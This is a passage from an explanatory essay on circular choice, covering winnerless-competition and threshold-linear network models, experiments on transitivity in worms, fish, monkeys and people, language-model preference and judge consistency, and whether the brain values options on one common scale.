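Neuroscientists came to these equations by studying smell. An odour triggers a pattern of activity in an insect's brain that changes from moment to moment but recurs reliably when the odour does. *Sensory Coding with Dynamically Competitive Networks* (Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues, 1999) proposed that the pattern comes from neurons competing with one another. *Dynamical Encoding by Networks of Competing Neuron Groups* (Rabinovich and colleagues, 2001) named the process "winnerless competition" and suggested that each input produces its own sequence of temporary winners. It estimated that N neurons can encode about e(N − 1)! sequences, or roughly a million for ten neurons, compared with only ten possible outcomes if the same number of neurons compete until there is a single lasting winner.

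Rabinovich's group then applied the idea to *Clione*, a sea slug without a visual system that hunts another mollusc. *Clione* normally swims head up, guided by a gravity organ in which a small stone presses on receptor neurons. When it detects prey, it loops about irregularly, as if searching at random. *Winnerless competition between sensory neurons generates chaos* (Varona, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2002) explained the search with a model of six receptors. A hunting neuron excites all six, which then become active one after another in a fixed order but at irregular intervals.

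The model fit the animal only loosely, because Varona and colleagues had to assume the strengths and layout of the inhibitory links. Recordings had shown that about 30% of the receptor pairs have such links and that the links are unequal. They arranged the receptors as two rings of three, with inhibition of 5 around one ring and 2 around the other, and weaker links between the rings. The second ring alone would be exactly at the threshold α + β = 2. They report that the irregular switching persists over a wide range of strengths.

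Latorre, Levi and Varona (2013), in *Transformation of Context-dependent Sensory Dynamics into Motor Behavior*, replaced the simple equations with more realistic neurons and compared the results with recordings. In their model, one of the six receptors stays dominant during ordinary swimming, when the stone presses on a single receptor, but the same six take turns when the hunting neuron excites them all. They recorded four receptors at once in a nervous system that a drug had put into its hunting state. The receptors alternated irregularly even though nothing was moving, which supports the idea that the switching arises inside the circuit. They call the model's irregular sequences "qualitatively similar" to the recorded ones in one place and "very similar" in another.

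A more demanding comparison comes from *Aplysia*, a larger sea slug, which swallows seaweed by pushing out a grasper, closing it and pulling it back. *The significance of dynamical architecture for adaptive responses to mechanical loads* (Shaw, Lyttle and colleagues, 2014) represents these three phases by three pools of neurons in a ring. Each pool inhibits one neighbour with strength γ and does not inhibit the other, so α is γ, β is 0, and activity lingers in each pool in turn when γ is above 2.

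Shaw and colleagues ran the model with very little spontaneous excitation, which made the pools linger, and with a million times more, which made them cycle at a steady pace. In the lingering version, signals from the grasper can delay the next pool until the grasper has moved far enough, so a heavier pull on the seaweed prolongs the pulling phase. Under a light load, this version drew seaweed in at 0.125 units a second, where one unit is the grasper's full range of movement, while the steady version pushed it out at 0.03. With adjusted timing, the steady version drew seaweed in at 0.102 units a second. It matched the lingering version only when its muscles were also 1.6 times as strong, and it then used more energy.

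The animals resembled the lingering version in several ways. Their pulling phase grew longer under load, their rhythm slowed when the researchers removed feedback from the muscles, and the variation in their burst lengths matched the lingering version better. This is reasonable evidence for long pauses that depend on feedback, but weaker evidence for the ring itself, because the comparison was with a generic steady rhythm and other circuits can also slow down in response to feedback.

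*A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* uses similar equations to model the brain area that sequences birdsong, but producing a known sequence does not test the model. The review *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* calls the concrete biological evidence for such dynamics "still sparse". The molluscan circuits do not choose between goals, since the phases of a swallow all serve feeding and *Clione*'s receptors signal directions. These circuits make it plausible that neurons can take turns through unequal inhibition, but they do not show that any animal's goals do so.

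### Threshold-linear networks

Carina Curto, Katherine Morrison and colleagues study a different set of equations, which are simple enough to connect a network's wiring diagram with its behaviour by proof. In a threshold-linear network, a neuron's activity moves towards its net input, which is a constant drive minus inhibition, or towards zero if the inhibition exceeds the drive:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + max(0, θ − Σ w_ij x_j)

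Here θ is the drive and w_ij is the strength with which neuron j inhibits neuron i. In the "combinatorial" version, a diagram of arrows fixes all the strengths. An arrow from j to i means that j inhibits i weakly, with strength 1 − ε, and a missing arrow means strong inhibition of 1 + δ. If an arrow runs in only one direction between two neurons, it points to the winner of the pair.

In the ring of three, 1 + δ corresponds to α and 1 − ε to β. The balance is again unstable when their sum exceeds 2, which here means δ > ε. The standard rules for these networks require ε < δ/(1 + δ), so every permitted ring of three alternates. Its turns don't grow longer, however, because a threshold-linear neuron's activity rises from zero as soon as its net input is positive. In May and Leonard's equations, a loop grows in proportion to its own activity, so one that has almost vanished recovers slowly.

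In a natural biological reading of the weak inhibition, the neurons in the diagram are excitatory, the arrows are the connections between them, and a separate population inhibits them all equally. Each arrow then cancels part of the shared inhibition, so a ring of excitatory connections produces circular choices without needing inhibitory connections arranged in a circle. *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025) connects the equations to spiking networks of this sort and derives a testable prediction. If inhibition acts fast enough, extra stimulation of the inhibitory neurons should lower their firing rate, even while the rest of the network is cycling.

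*Combinatorial geometry of neural codes, neural data analysis, and neural networks* (2022) proves that a network can keep changing only if its diagram has a directed cycle in which at least one arrow is one-way, and that the simple ring is the only three-neuron network that keeps changing. A network whose options are strictly ranked, with every one-way arrow pointing up the ranking, therefore always stops changing.

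In larger networks, however, a cycle does not guarantee alternation. A conjecture held that a group of neurons can stay steadily active together only if every pair has arrows both ways and no outside neuron receives an arrow from every member. *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture* (Geneson, July 2026) disproved it with a network that can settle with all six neurons active, although many of the pairs lack one or both arrows. The network contains cycles, including one in which neuron 1 beats neuron 4, neuron 4 beats neuron 6, and neuron 6 beats neuron 1. Those three alone would alternate forever, but in the full network they can all stay active in a stable state. The most active neuron in that state is neuron 6, which loses to two of the others when paired with each alone.

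The counterexample works when the inhibition is barely strong enough to make the ring of three alternate. Geneson also proved the conjecture for every network of n neurons (apart from borderline cases) in which ε is at most δ/(δ + n − 2). For three neurons, this condition covers the whole permitted range.

So far, these networks reproduce animal movements because their designers chose the wiring to do so. Members of the group have built a 24-neuron network that holds five gaits of four-legged animals, and another that reproduces the swimming directions of *Clione*. *Attractor-based models for sequences and pattern generation in neural circuits* presents such networks as an alternative to the coupled oscillators that modellers usually use for rhythms. These models show that the equations are versatile but leave open whether any spinal cord uses them.

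### What an animal would do

In a ring like May and Leonard's, no option can win outright, because even when one loop has all the activity, the loop that beats it can still grow. An animal with such a circuit might respond in several ways when all three options are present.

If the circuit settles, all three loops stay partly active. For movements that can blend, such as turning towards several sources of food, the animal might head somewhere between them. Eating and fleeing don't blend, so a later stage would have to pick one. With equal links and a little noise, that stage would pick each of the three options about a third of the time. Unequal links leave some loops more active than others, and a stage that always picked the most active loop would then keep picking the same option. Which option that is would depend on all the links together, and it could be one that loses when paired with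 one of the others.

If the circuit alternates, the animal pursues A, then C, then B, and an observer who looks only once sees just the option being pursued at that moment. The order is informative because each option should give way to the one that beats it. Removing an option is more informative. If C is removed while the animal is pursuing A, A stays in control permanently, even though the animal was not pursuing C at the time. If B is removed instead, C takes over from A and keeps control.

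The choice can also depend on history if even the weaker inhibition is strong enough for a fully active loop to suppress the loop that normally beats it, as when α = 2 and β = 1.2. From an even start, A still beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but B can now beat A if it starts with more than five times A's activity. With all three options present, the loop that gets far enough ahead silences the others and keeps control until something disturbs it. The animal appears decisive each time, but its choice may vary with what it was doing when the options appeared.

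Circular choices between pairs, such as the nematode worm's, do not distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to offer all three options at once, vary which one arrives first, and keep watching after the first choice.

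## Do animals, people and language models choose in circles?

No known published experiment matches McCulloch's report that rats chose food over sex, sex over avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock over food. A later study found that most hungry rats chose sex over food. The evidence of circular choice is better in other animals, but clear cases are rare, and the best understood one does not come from three goals that inhibit one another in a ring.

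### The hundred rats

McCulloch credited the result to "animal psychologists" but named no study, and his phrase "say, a hundred male rats" sounds more like an illustration than a count. One possible source is a research programme at Columbia University that began with a plan of 1925. Warden, in *Animal Motivation*, describes its aim as measuring and comparing the drives of hunger, thirst, maternity and sex. The researchers used an "obstruction method", in which a rat has to cross an electrified grid to reach what it wants. Scoring each drive by the number of crossings always produces a ranking, so these scores could not have revealed a circle. A rat that crosses the grid for food has also chosen food over avoiding a shock, which is the reverse of what McCulloch reported, although a stronger shock might stop it.

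Sachs and Marsan (1972), in *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, tested the choice between food and sex directly. They kept 30 male rats without food for 0, 1, 2, 4 or 6 days, then gave each one food and a receptive female together for up to 30 minutes. All had last mated a week earlier. Of the 24 hungry males, 17 mated before eating anything, five ate briefly first, and two ate without mating. Hunger did slow them down, though. Among the males that ejaculated twice, fed males took an average of 9 seconds to mount for the first time, and males that had fasted for six days took 100 seconds.

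Sachs and Marsan also mention a 1938 experiment in which male rats in a T-shaped maze chose food on 62% of trials, but they consider it hard to interpret because the experiment didn't control the rats' deprivation well enough. If rats in McCulloch's conditions do prefer sex to food, his other two claims give an ordinary ranking, with sex first, avoiding a shock second and food third.

McCulloch's evidence about rectangles is a little firmer. In *Machines That Think and Want*, he reports that choices among them were circular both "on the average and by the single subject", and that he at first discarded the data as inconsistent. Pooling people who disagree cannot explain a circle in one person's choices. However, the rectangles were "very similar", so chance could more easily have produced the circles, and he did not say how many times anyone compared them.

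### Telling a circle from noise

Few animals choose the same option every time, so researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Let P(A,B) be the probability of choosing A when the options are A and B. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half, so is P(A,C). Under strong stochastic transitivity, P(A,C) must also be no smaller than either of the other two.

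Suppose an animal chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Choosing A over C 60% of the time would satisfy the weak condition, but the strong condition requires at least 80%. A circular preference violates both conditions. Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, treat meeting the weak condition as evidence only that the options have an order, and meeting the strong condition as evidence that each option has a value on a common scale.

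Random choice and random wiring both produce a circle a quarter of the time, as shown earlier. McCulloch, in *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, put the rate for six neurons wired by chance at "half the time". That is correct only if A already beats B and B already beats C, which leaves only the result between A and C to chance.

The false circle produced by pooling the choices of McCulloch's three voters is known as Condorcet's paradox. It also arises if a third of a group ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, because two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) propose reporting two numbers with any pooled ranking: the share of circular triplets and the "consensus error", which measures how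 well the ranking reflects individual choices. They expect both to rise when subjects like the options about equally.

Even a repeated choice may not express a preference. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze, the same mice visited both arms equally often and hardly drank.

### A circle in worms

The strongest evidence comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, 2019) placed 100 to 200 genetically identical worms at the centre of a dish. They put one attractive chemical in two opposite quarters and a second chemical in the other two. A drug at each spot immobilised the worms on arrival, so each worm chose only once. After at least an hour, the researchers counted the worms in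 each quarter.

The experiment tested all 378 pairs of 28 options (seven chemicals at various strengths and a plain buffer). In more than 85% of cases, the worms preferred whichever chemical was more attractive when tested against buffer, as a common scale would predict. The options form 3,276 sets of three, but many comparisons had few repeats, and only 351 sets gave a statistically clear answer. Of the 243 clear sets with three different chemicals, about seven (3%) were fully circular.

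Iwanir and colleagues then adjusted the doses and found a circle that held up over 14 days of experiments. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Because the researchers searched for this combination, the result shows that a circle can exist but not how often worms encounter one in nature.

Each worm made only one choice, so Condorcet's paradox could have produced the cycle. To check, the researchers retested the minority that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. On the second trial these worms mostly chose diacetyl, so as a group they did not have a lasting preference for trimethylthiazole.

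An experiment with all three odours gives another reason to reject the paradox. When the third option was buffer, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, only about 10% of worms chose trimethylthiazole, but diacetyl now beat isoamyl alcohol by about two to one. Diacetyl's share rose from roughly a third to more than half. This could not happen in any mixture of worms with fixed rankings, because a worm that picks diacetyl from all three odours must rank it above isoamyl alcohol, and so would also have picked it from those two. The doses differed slightly from those in the circle, but the result shows that the worms' response to one odour depends on which others are present.

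#### Inside a sensory neuron

To find out how the odours affect each other, Iwanir and colleagues fixed a filter paper soaked in one odour inside the lid of the dish, so that the odour spread evenly and gave the worms no direction to follow. They then tested the worms' attraction to a drop of another odour. A weak background of diacetyl greatly reduced the attraction to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate one turned it into repulsion. A background of trimethylthiazole did not reduce the attraction to diacetyl. Trimethylthiazole interfered with the attraction to isoamyl alcohol in a similar one-sided way, but more mildly.

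They traced the strong effect to a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both trimethylthiazole and diacetyl and promote forward movement. Recordings showed that AWA responded less to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the background. Mutant worms helped to establish the cause:

- Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl. Other neurons therefore produce a weak repulsion that AWA normally outweighs.
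- Worms with a defect in AWC, another pair of sensory neurons, behaved like normal worms, so AWC is not necessary for the switch.
- Worms that lacked ODR-10, AWA's receptor for diacetyl, still approached trimethylthiazole, and a diacetyl background no longer repelled them from it.

Iwanir and colleagues propose that diacetyl acts through ODR-10 to weaken AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, so that repulsion outweighs attraction. The recordings do not fully explain the behavior, because trimethylthiazole also weakened AWA's response to diacetyl without making diacetyl less attractive.

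A made-up example shows how one-sided interference makes a circle. Suppose that each odour has a fixed attraction when presented alone: 6 for isoamyl alcohol, 4 for trimethylthiazole and 2 for diacetyl. Trimethylthiazole lowers the attraction of isoamyl alcohol by 5, diacetyl lowers that of trimethylthiazole by 4, and the worm always goes to the odour with the highest remaining attraction. When offered two odours at a time, the worm chooses trimethylthiazole over isoamyl alcohol (4 against 1), diacetyl over trimethylthiazole (2 against 0), and isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl (6 against 2).

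| Odours present | Isoamyl alcohol | Trimethylthiazole | Diacetyl | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethylthiazole and isoamyl alcohol | 1 | 4 | – | Trimethylthiazole |
| Isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl | 6 | – | 2 | Isoamyl alcohol |
| Diacetyl and trimethylthiazole | – | 0 | 2 | Diacetyl |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 2 | Diacetyl |

The last row also has the same order as the experiment with all three odours: diacetyl, then isoamyl alcohol, then trimethylthiazole.

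The worm's odours all serve one goal, finding food, whereas McCulloch's ring had three goals. A single type of neuron detects two of the odours. Interference accounts for two of the preferences in the circle, but isoamyl alcohol can beat diacetyl simply by being more attractive. Iwanir and colleagues point out that a single one-sided interference effect is enough to make a circle. They also found violations of transitivity more often in sets of odours alone than in sets that mixed odours with salts. This fits their explanation, because two odours are more likely to share a sensory neuron than an odour and a salt are.

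### Bees, birds, fish and monkeys

Honeybees and grey jays are the usual examples of animals that choose in circles. Bateson (2002) notes that both species violated weak and strong stochastic transitivity when they chose between foods that differed in two ways.

The jays were collecting food to store. They could take one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins at 42 cm, or three at 56 cm. Every jay preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. A jay would produce this pattern if an extra 14 cm mattered more than one extra raisin, but an extra 28 cm did not matter more than two extra raisins. Mr. S., the professor in an earlier example, weighed rank and salary in a similar way. Strictly, a jay that is indifferent between one raisin and three has not chosen in a circle.

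The evidence from honey bees is less clear. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) suggests that animals may compare options with each other instead of valuing each one separately, but the choices of 12 of its bees fit both accounts, so only the remaining bees' choices support comparison. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, notes that in earlier research most tested bees were stochastically transitive but some were not.

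An animal's state can also produce apparent violations. A bird that has fed from a rich set of options may be less hungry than one that has fed from a poor set, and so may choose differently. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, studied starlings whose choices shifted when a third, inferior option was added. The shift appeared only when the birds' state differed between the tests. The experiment did not test for circles, but a circle measured over several days could also result from changes in the animal's state.

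Fish provide the clearest case of transitive choice. Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues gave 40 female convict cichlids three males of different sizes, two at a time, and measured how long each female spent near each male. Thirty-six females had transitive preferences, meaning they did not choose in a circle, compared with the 30 expected by chance (p = 0.016). Their preferences were also strongest between the males they ranked first and last, as strong stochastic transitivity predicts. The rule that a female prefers males about 30% larger than herself correctly predicted 78% of the choices between two males. A female that always followed this rule could not choose in a circle, because she would rank all males by how close they were to one ideal size.

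Each female faced each pair only once, so the four circular females may have been inconsistent, but they still affected the pooled result. A majority preferred medium males to small ones, and a majority of 21 to 19 preferred small males to large ones. Without the four circular females, large males would have beaten small ones by 19 to 17. The pooled order also hid the most common individual ranking, which put large males first. Larger females tended to prefer larger males, and the researchers warn against treating a majority order as any individual's preference.

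Yamada's experiment with marmosets suggests that many apparent circles are noise. Six monkeys chose between every pair of five foods, twice when sated, twice when hungry and twice in an intermediate state. On average, 15.8% of food triplets were circular when the monkeys were sated and 15.4% in the intermediate state, but only 5.4% when they were hungry. Their overall food preferences did not change significantly between conditions. Hunger mainly made them choose their preferred foods more reliably.

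Yamada's way of counting triplets makes unreliable choices look circular. Each marmoset chose twice from each pair, so a set of three foods has eight combinations of one choice per pair, and he counted each combination separately. If a marmoset chooses A over B both times and B over C both times, but chooses A once and C once from the remaining pair, half of the eight combinations are circular, even though it has shown no steady preference for C over A. Sated marmosets split their choices on 43% of pairs and hungry ones on 30%, while random choice would give 50%. McCulloch's rats were hungry too, so if they resembled the marmosets, their choices should have been relatively orderly.

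Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues report that earlier studies of other species found strongly transitive choices in slime moulds, starlings and domestic hens, but that an experiment on the mating preferences of túngara frogs was inconclusive.

### People and changing rankings

The best-known human experiment is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last paid $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. The students saw the chances as sectors of a circle, not as numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Several students chose the larger prize between neighbours but the better chance between gambles at opposite ends of the list, which made their choices circular. Tversky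 had selected the eight students from 18 volunteers because they showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so the result is weak evidence of how common it is.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not establish a circular preference. A person's ranking may change from moment to moment, which can produce Condorcet's paradox within that one person. Someone who spends a third of the time with each of the three rankings above will choose A over B, B over C and C over A each two thirds of the time, without ever having a circular preference.

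They proposed a stricter test. In any ranking without ties, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true. Averaged over any mixture of rankings, therefore,

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

If a subject chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, the three proportions sum to 1.8, which a changing but transitive ranking can explain. A rate of 70% gives a sum of 2.1, which is too high for such a ranking to explain. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found many of the results consistent with transitive preferences. Pfefferle and colleagues cite this work as showing that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

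This defence of transitivity does not fully restore a common scale, because a person whose ranking keeps changing has a scale at each moment but no single one that governs all the choices. It also cannot account for every pattern of choice. Whether rankings are fixed or changing, adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular if the mixture of rankings stays the same. The worms' response to diacetyl breaks that rule, as does a result that Bateson reports for rufous hummingbirds. All four birds tested chose a flower with moderately variable nectar more often when there were three kinds of flower than when there were two.

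### When a circle gets more food

The biologist Alasdair Houston pointed out in 1997 that an option's value to an animal can depend on what else is available. In 2014 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston published a model in which an animal that obtains food as fast as possible can still choose in a circle. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) illustrates the result with someone who prefers apples to oranges and cherries to apples, but takes oranges over cherries. In the model, this can happen because a food may soon disappear or a better one may soon appear. Natural selection may therefore not remove circular preferences, even though an animal could waste effort going round them.

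A simpler example than theirs shows how timing can matter. An animal finds two of the following foods. It has time to eat both, but the second may be gone by the time it finishes the first.

| Food | Units of energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When the animal chooses between A and B, whichever food it leaves will be gone before it finishes the other, so it takes A, which is worth more. For the same reason, it takes B over C. Between C and A, it takes C first, because it can eat C in three minutes and still find A, for a total of 4 units. If it started with A, it would lose C and get only 3.

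An observer who records only what the animal takes first sees it choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But the animal compares all its options on one scale, the total energy it obtains, and always picks the larger amount. The circle disappears once the last choice is described as "C and then A" over "A alone". Circular choices in real animals may have the same explanation when the animal can expect to return to what it left, or when the available food is a clue to what will come next. In the worm experiment, the worms could not return because the drug immobilised each one on arrival, though their habits could still have evolved where returning was possible.

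The model shows that circular choice can be useful, but it doesn't show that natural selection produced any known case of it. Iwanir and colleagues note that the odour concentrations in their dishes may not be typical of those the worm meets in nature. The worm's circular choices could be a harmless side effect of a sensory system that works well at ordinary concentrations.

### Language models

Researchers can give a language model, a program that responds to text with text, thousands of choices between pairs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two described outcomes they would prefer, and estimated the chance that their preferences among three outcomes would form a circle. That chance fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. The largest models' choices also fit a common scale well. Both results come from models dating from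 early 2025 or before, and more capable models have since replaced them.

Circles are more common when models judge other models' writing. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a popular way of ranking models, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They found that the judges' verdicts were not transitive, so the ranking could change with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a single scale to the results raised the ranking's correlation with one based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

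*TrustJudge* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 15.2% of cases with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. This count includes contradictory ties, as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C, which violate transitivity but are not circles. Part of the inconsistency came from how the judge's output was converted into a verdict. A method that used the judge's probabilities for the possible verdicts, rather than only its most likely answer, cut the rate to 4.4%.

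The difference between the rates for outcomes and essays is probably due in large part to what the models were comparing. Two outcomes that differ greatly in value are easy to rank, whereas two competent answers may each be better in some respects. The rates do not show that models use differently wired networks to choose between outcomes and to judge essays.

### How often, and from what wiring

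The available rates differ in what they count:

| Choosers | What the rate counts | Circular |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Sets of three options | 25% |
| Marmosets, sated | Combinations of single choices | 15.8% |
| Cichlids | Females, each tested once per pair | 10% |
| Marmosets, hungry | Combinations of single choices | 5.4% |
| People, in a study Yamada cites | Sets of three options | 4% |
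| Worms | Clear sets of three different chemicals | 3% |
| Largest language models of early 2025 | Sets of three described outcomes | Below 1% |

The marmoset and cichlid rates include inconsistent choices, so they probably overstate how common steady circles are. The worm rate leaves out most of the unclear results, but Iwanir and colleagues warn that a different set of chemicals would give a different percentage. Options that are close in overall value but differ in several respects seem the most likely to produce circles. An experimenter who chooses such options will find more circles than an animal's everyday choices would produce.

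Even a well-established circle of choices doesn't reveal its cause, because a ring of inhibition, interference inside a sensory neuron, a rule that ignores small differences and a sensible response to disappearing food can all produce the same three choices. In the worms, interventions separated these possibilities. When diacetyl was spread evenly, the worms had no rival source to approach, yet they avoided trimethylthiazole. If diacetyl had merely blocked approach, they should have become indifferent to it. Removing a single receptor abolished the effect.

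Evidence for McCulloch's circuit would have to show three separate loops and the inhibitory links between them. Cutting the link from C to A should allow A's act when A and C are both present, without changing the choices between A and B or between B and C. None of these choice experiments has identified such a circuit.

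## Does the brain put all values on one scale?

McCulloch took a circle of choices as proof that values have no common measure. But many neuroscientists who study choice now believe that the brain values options in a "common currency" and chooses the one worth most. A common currency is a single scale on which the sizes of values matter as well as their order, so one drink can be worth exactly three of another rather than just worth more.

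The dispute is about whether the brain contains a quantity that represents each option's value and determines the choice. The rarity of circular choices does not settle this, because a scale can describe transitive choices even if the chooser never uses one. The economist Milton Friedman compared consistent choosers to an expert billiards player, who shoots as if he had mastered geometry but may not know any.

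### One body, one currency

The oldest argument for a common currency is based on behavior rather than neural recordings. In 1975, the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that because an animal cannot eat, drink and flee at the same time, its tendencies to do these things must meet at a "final common path", where they compete in the same terms. The physiologist Michel Cabanac later proposed that pleasure is the common currency, so that a cold and hungry person would weigh the pleasure of getting warm against the pleasure of eating.

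An animal has only one body, so it must choose between acts, but it can do so without ranking them on a single scale of value. In McCulloch's six-neuron net, inhibition decides between each pair of the three acts without measuring them by a common quantity.

A better argument is that values leave the brain less to store and revise. Sripada (2026) calls this the "How else?" argument in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, and claims that without values, even the trade-offs between two goods become prohibitively complex to store. Suppose an animal knows ten foods and meets each in ten amounts, which makes 100 options and 4,950 pairs. If its brain stored a preference for every pair, a change of appetite for one food could mean revising the 900 preferences that compare it with other foods. If its brain stored a value for each option instead, it would have to revise only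 ten values. This is a good reason for an animal with many options to use a single scale, but it matters much less for a circuit that chooses among three acts.

### Apple juice and grape juice

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School looked for a common scale of value in single neurons. In a 2006 study, they offered macaque monkeys two juices at a time in varying amounts and recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives an example of how they inferred values from choices. A monkey usually prefers grape juice to apple juice, but when offered three units of apple or one of grape, it takes each half the time, so one unit of grape is worth three of apple to this monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and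 the Computation of Subjective Value* (2011) that this method assumes a juice's value grows in proportion to its amount.

With one unit of apple juice as the unit of value, the monkey's choices look like this:

| Offer | Value of the apple | Value of the grape | Usual choice | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple or 1 grape | 1 | 3 | Grape | 3 |
| 3 apple or 1 grape | 3 | 3 | Either | 3 |
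| 6 apple or 1 grape | 6 | 3 | Apple | 6 |
| 3 apple or 2 grape | 3 | 6 | Grape | 6 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. "Offer value" cells followed the value of one juice, as in the second or third column. "Chosen value" cells followed the value of the juice the monkey chose, as in the last column. A third group signalled which juice the monkey took, whatever the amount. The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common currency, because they fired at the same rate for six units of apple juice as for two of grape.

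The neurons' firing did not depend on where the juice symbols appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes. Grattan and Glimcher (2014), in *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, confirmed this with eye movements to 81 positions. The neurons therefore seem to encode the value of goods rather than of movements.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) then added a third juice and offered the three in pairs. The monkeys generally preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. A cell's response to B was usually the same whether the alternative was A or C, a property called menu invariance. Fixed values rule out circular choices, so the researchers suggested that transitive choice may originate in single neurons. But these monkeys chose transitively, so the experiment could not show what the neurons would do during circular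 choices.

All three juices also serve one goal, drinking. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment by Watson and Platt that comes closer to the choice McCulloch's rats faced. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of orbitofrontal neurons followed this trade-off. The scale also changes with the animal's needs. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, some rewards lost value faster than others, and the neurons' responses fell accordingly.

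Brain imaging extends the evidence to people. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed such studies and argued that a region including part of the orbitofrontal cortex represents values in a common currency. According to Sripada, activity there and in the ventral striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) doubts that there is a common currency, but cites an experiment in which activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces. However, a scanner averages the activity of many neurons, so two goods could activate different cells in the same region.

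### Interfering with the signals

A neuron's firing can follow value without influencing the choice. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) tested for such an influence by electrically stimulating monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. Weak currents biased choices in a predictable direction, and strong ones made choices more variable. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either.

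The evidence from rodents is mixed. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), inactivating the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the exchange rate between two drinks erratic. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from inactivating the inner part. Rats' orbitofrontal value signals may support learning more than choosing, since disrupting them in a task that separates the two mainly affected learning.

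Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study of people with orbitofrontal damage, who violated transitivity more often than matched controls when choosing between foods. They infer that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. But the damage might only make choices less reliable, as satiety seems to have done in the marmosets.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021) accept in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that people can work out values when they need to, but doubt that brains usually choose that way. Someone offered an orange or a car can choose without assigning a value to either. For example, they might take the orange if they are very thirsty, or the car if they need to travel.

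People can use shortcuts when choices are harder. For example, someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. This "priority heuristic" reproduces many known patterns of human choice, including some intransitive ones, without giving any option an overall value.

A brain can also learn what to do without learning what each act is worth. In actor-critic learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and an "actor" stores how strongly the animal tends to perform each act. An act becomes more likely when its outcome is better than predicted and less likely when its outcome is worse. Hayden and Niv imagine four acts that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's final strengths may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always performs the third act, which yields as much juice as any other, but the strengths do not show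 that the fourth act is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

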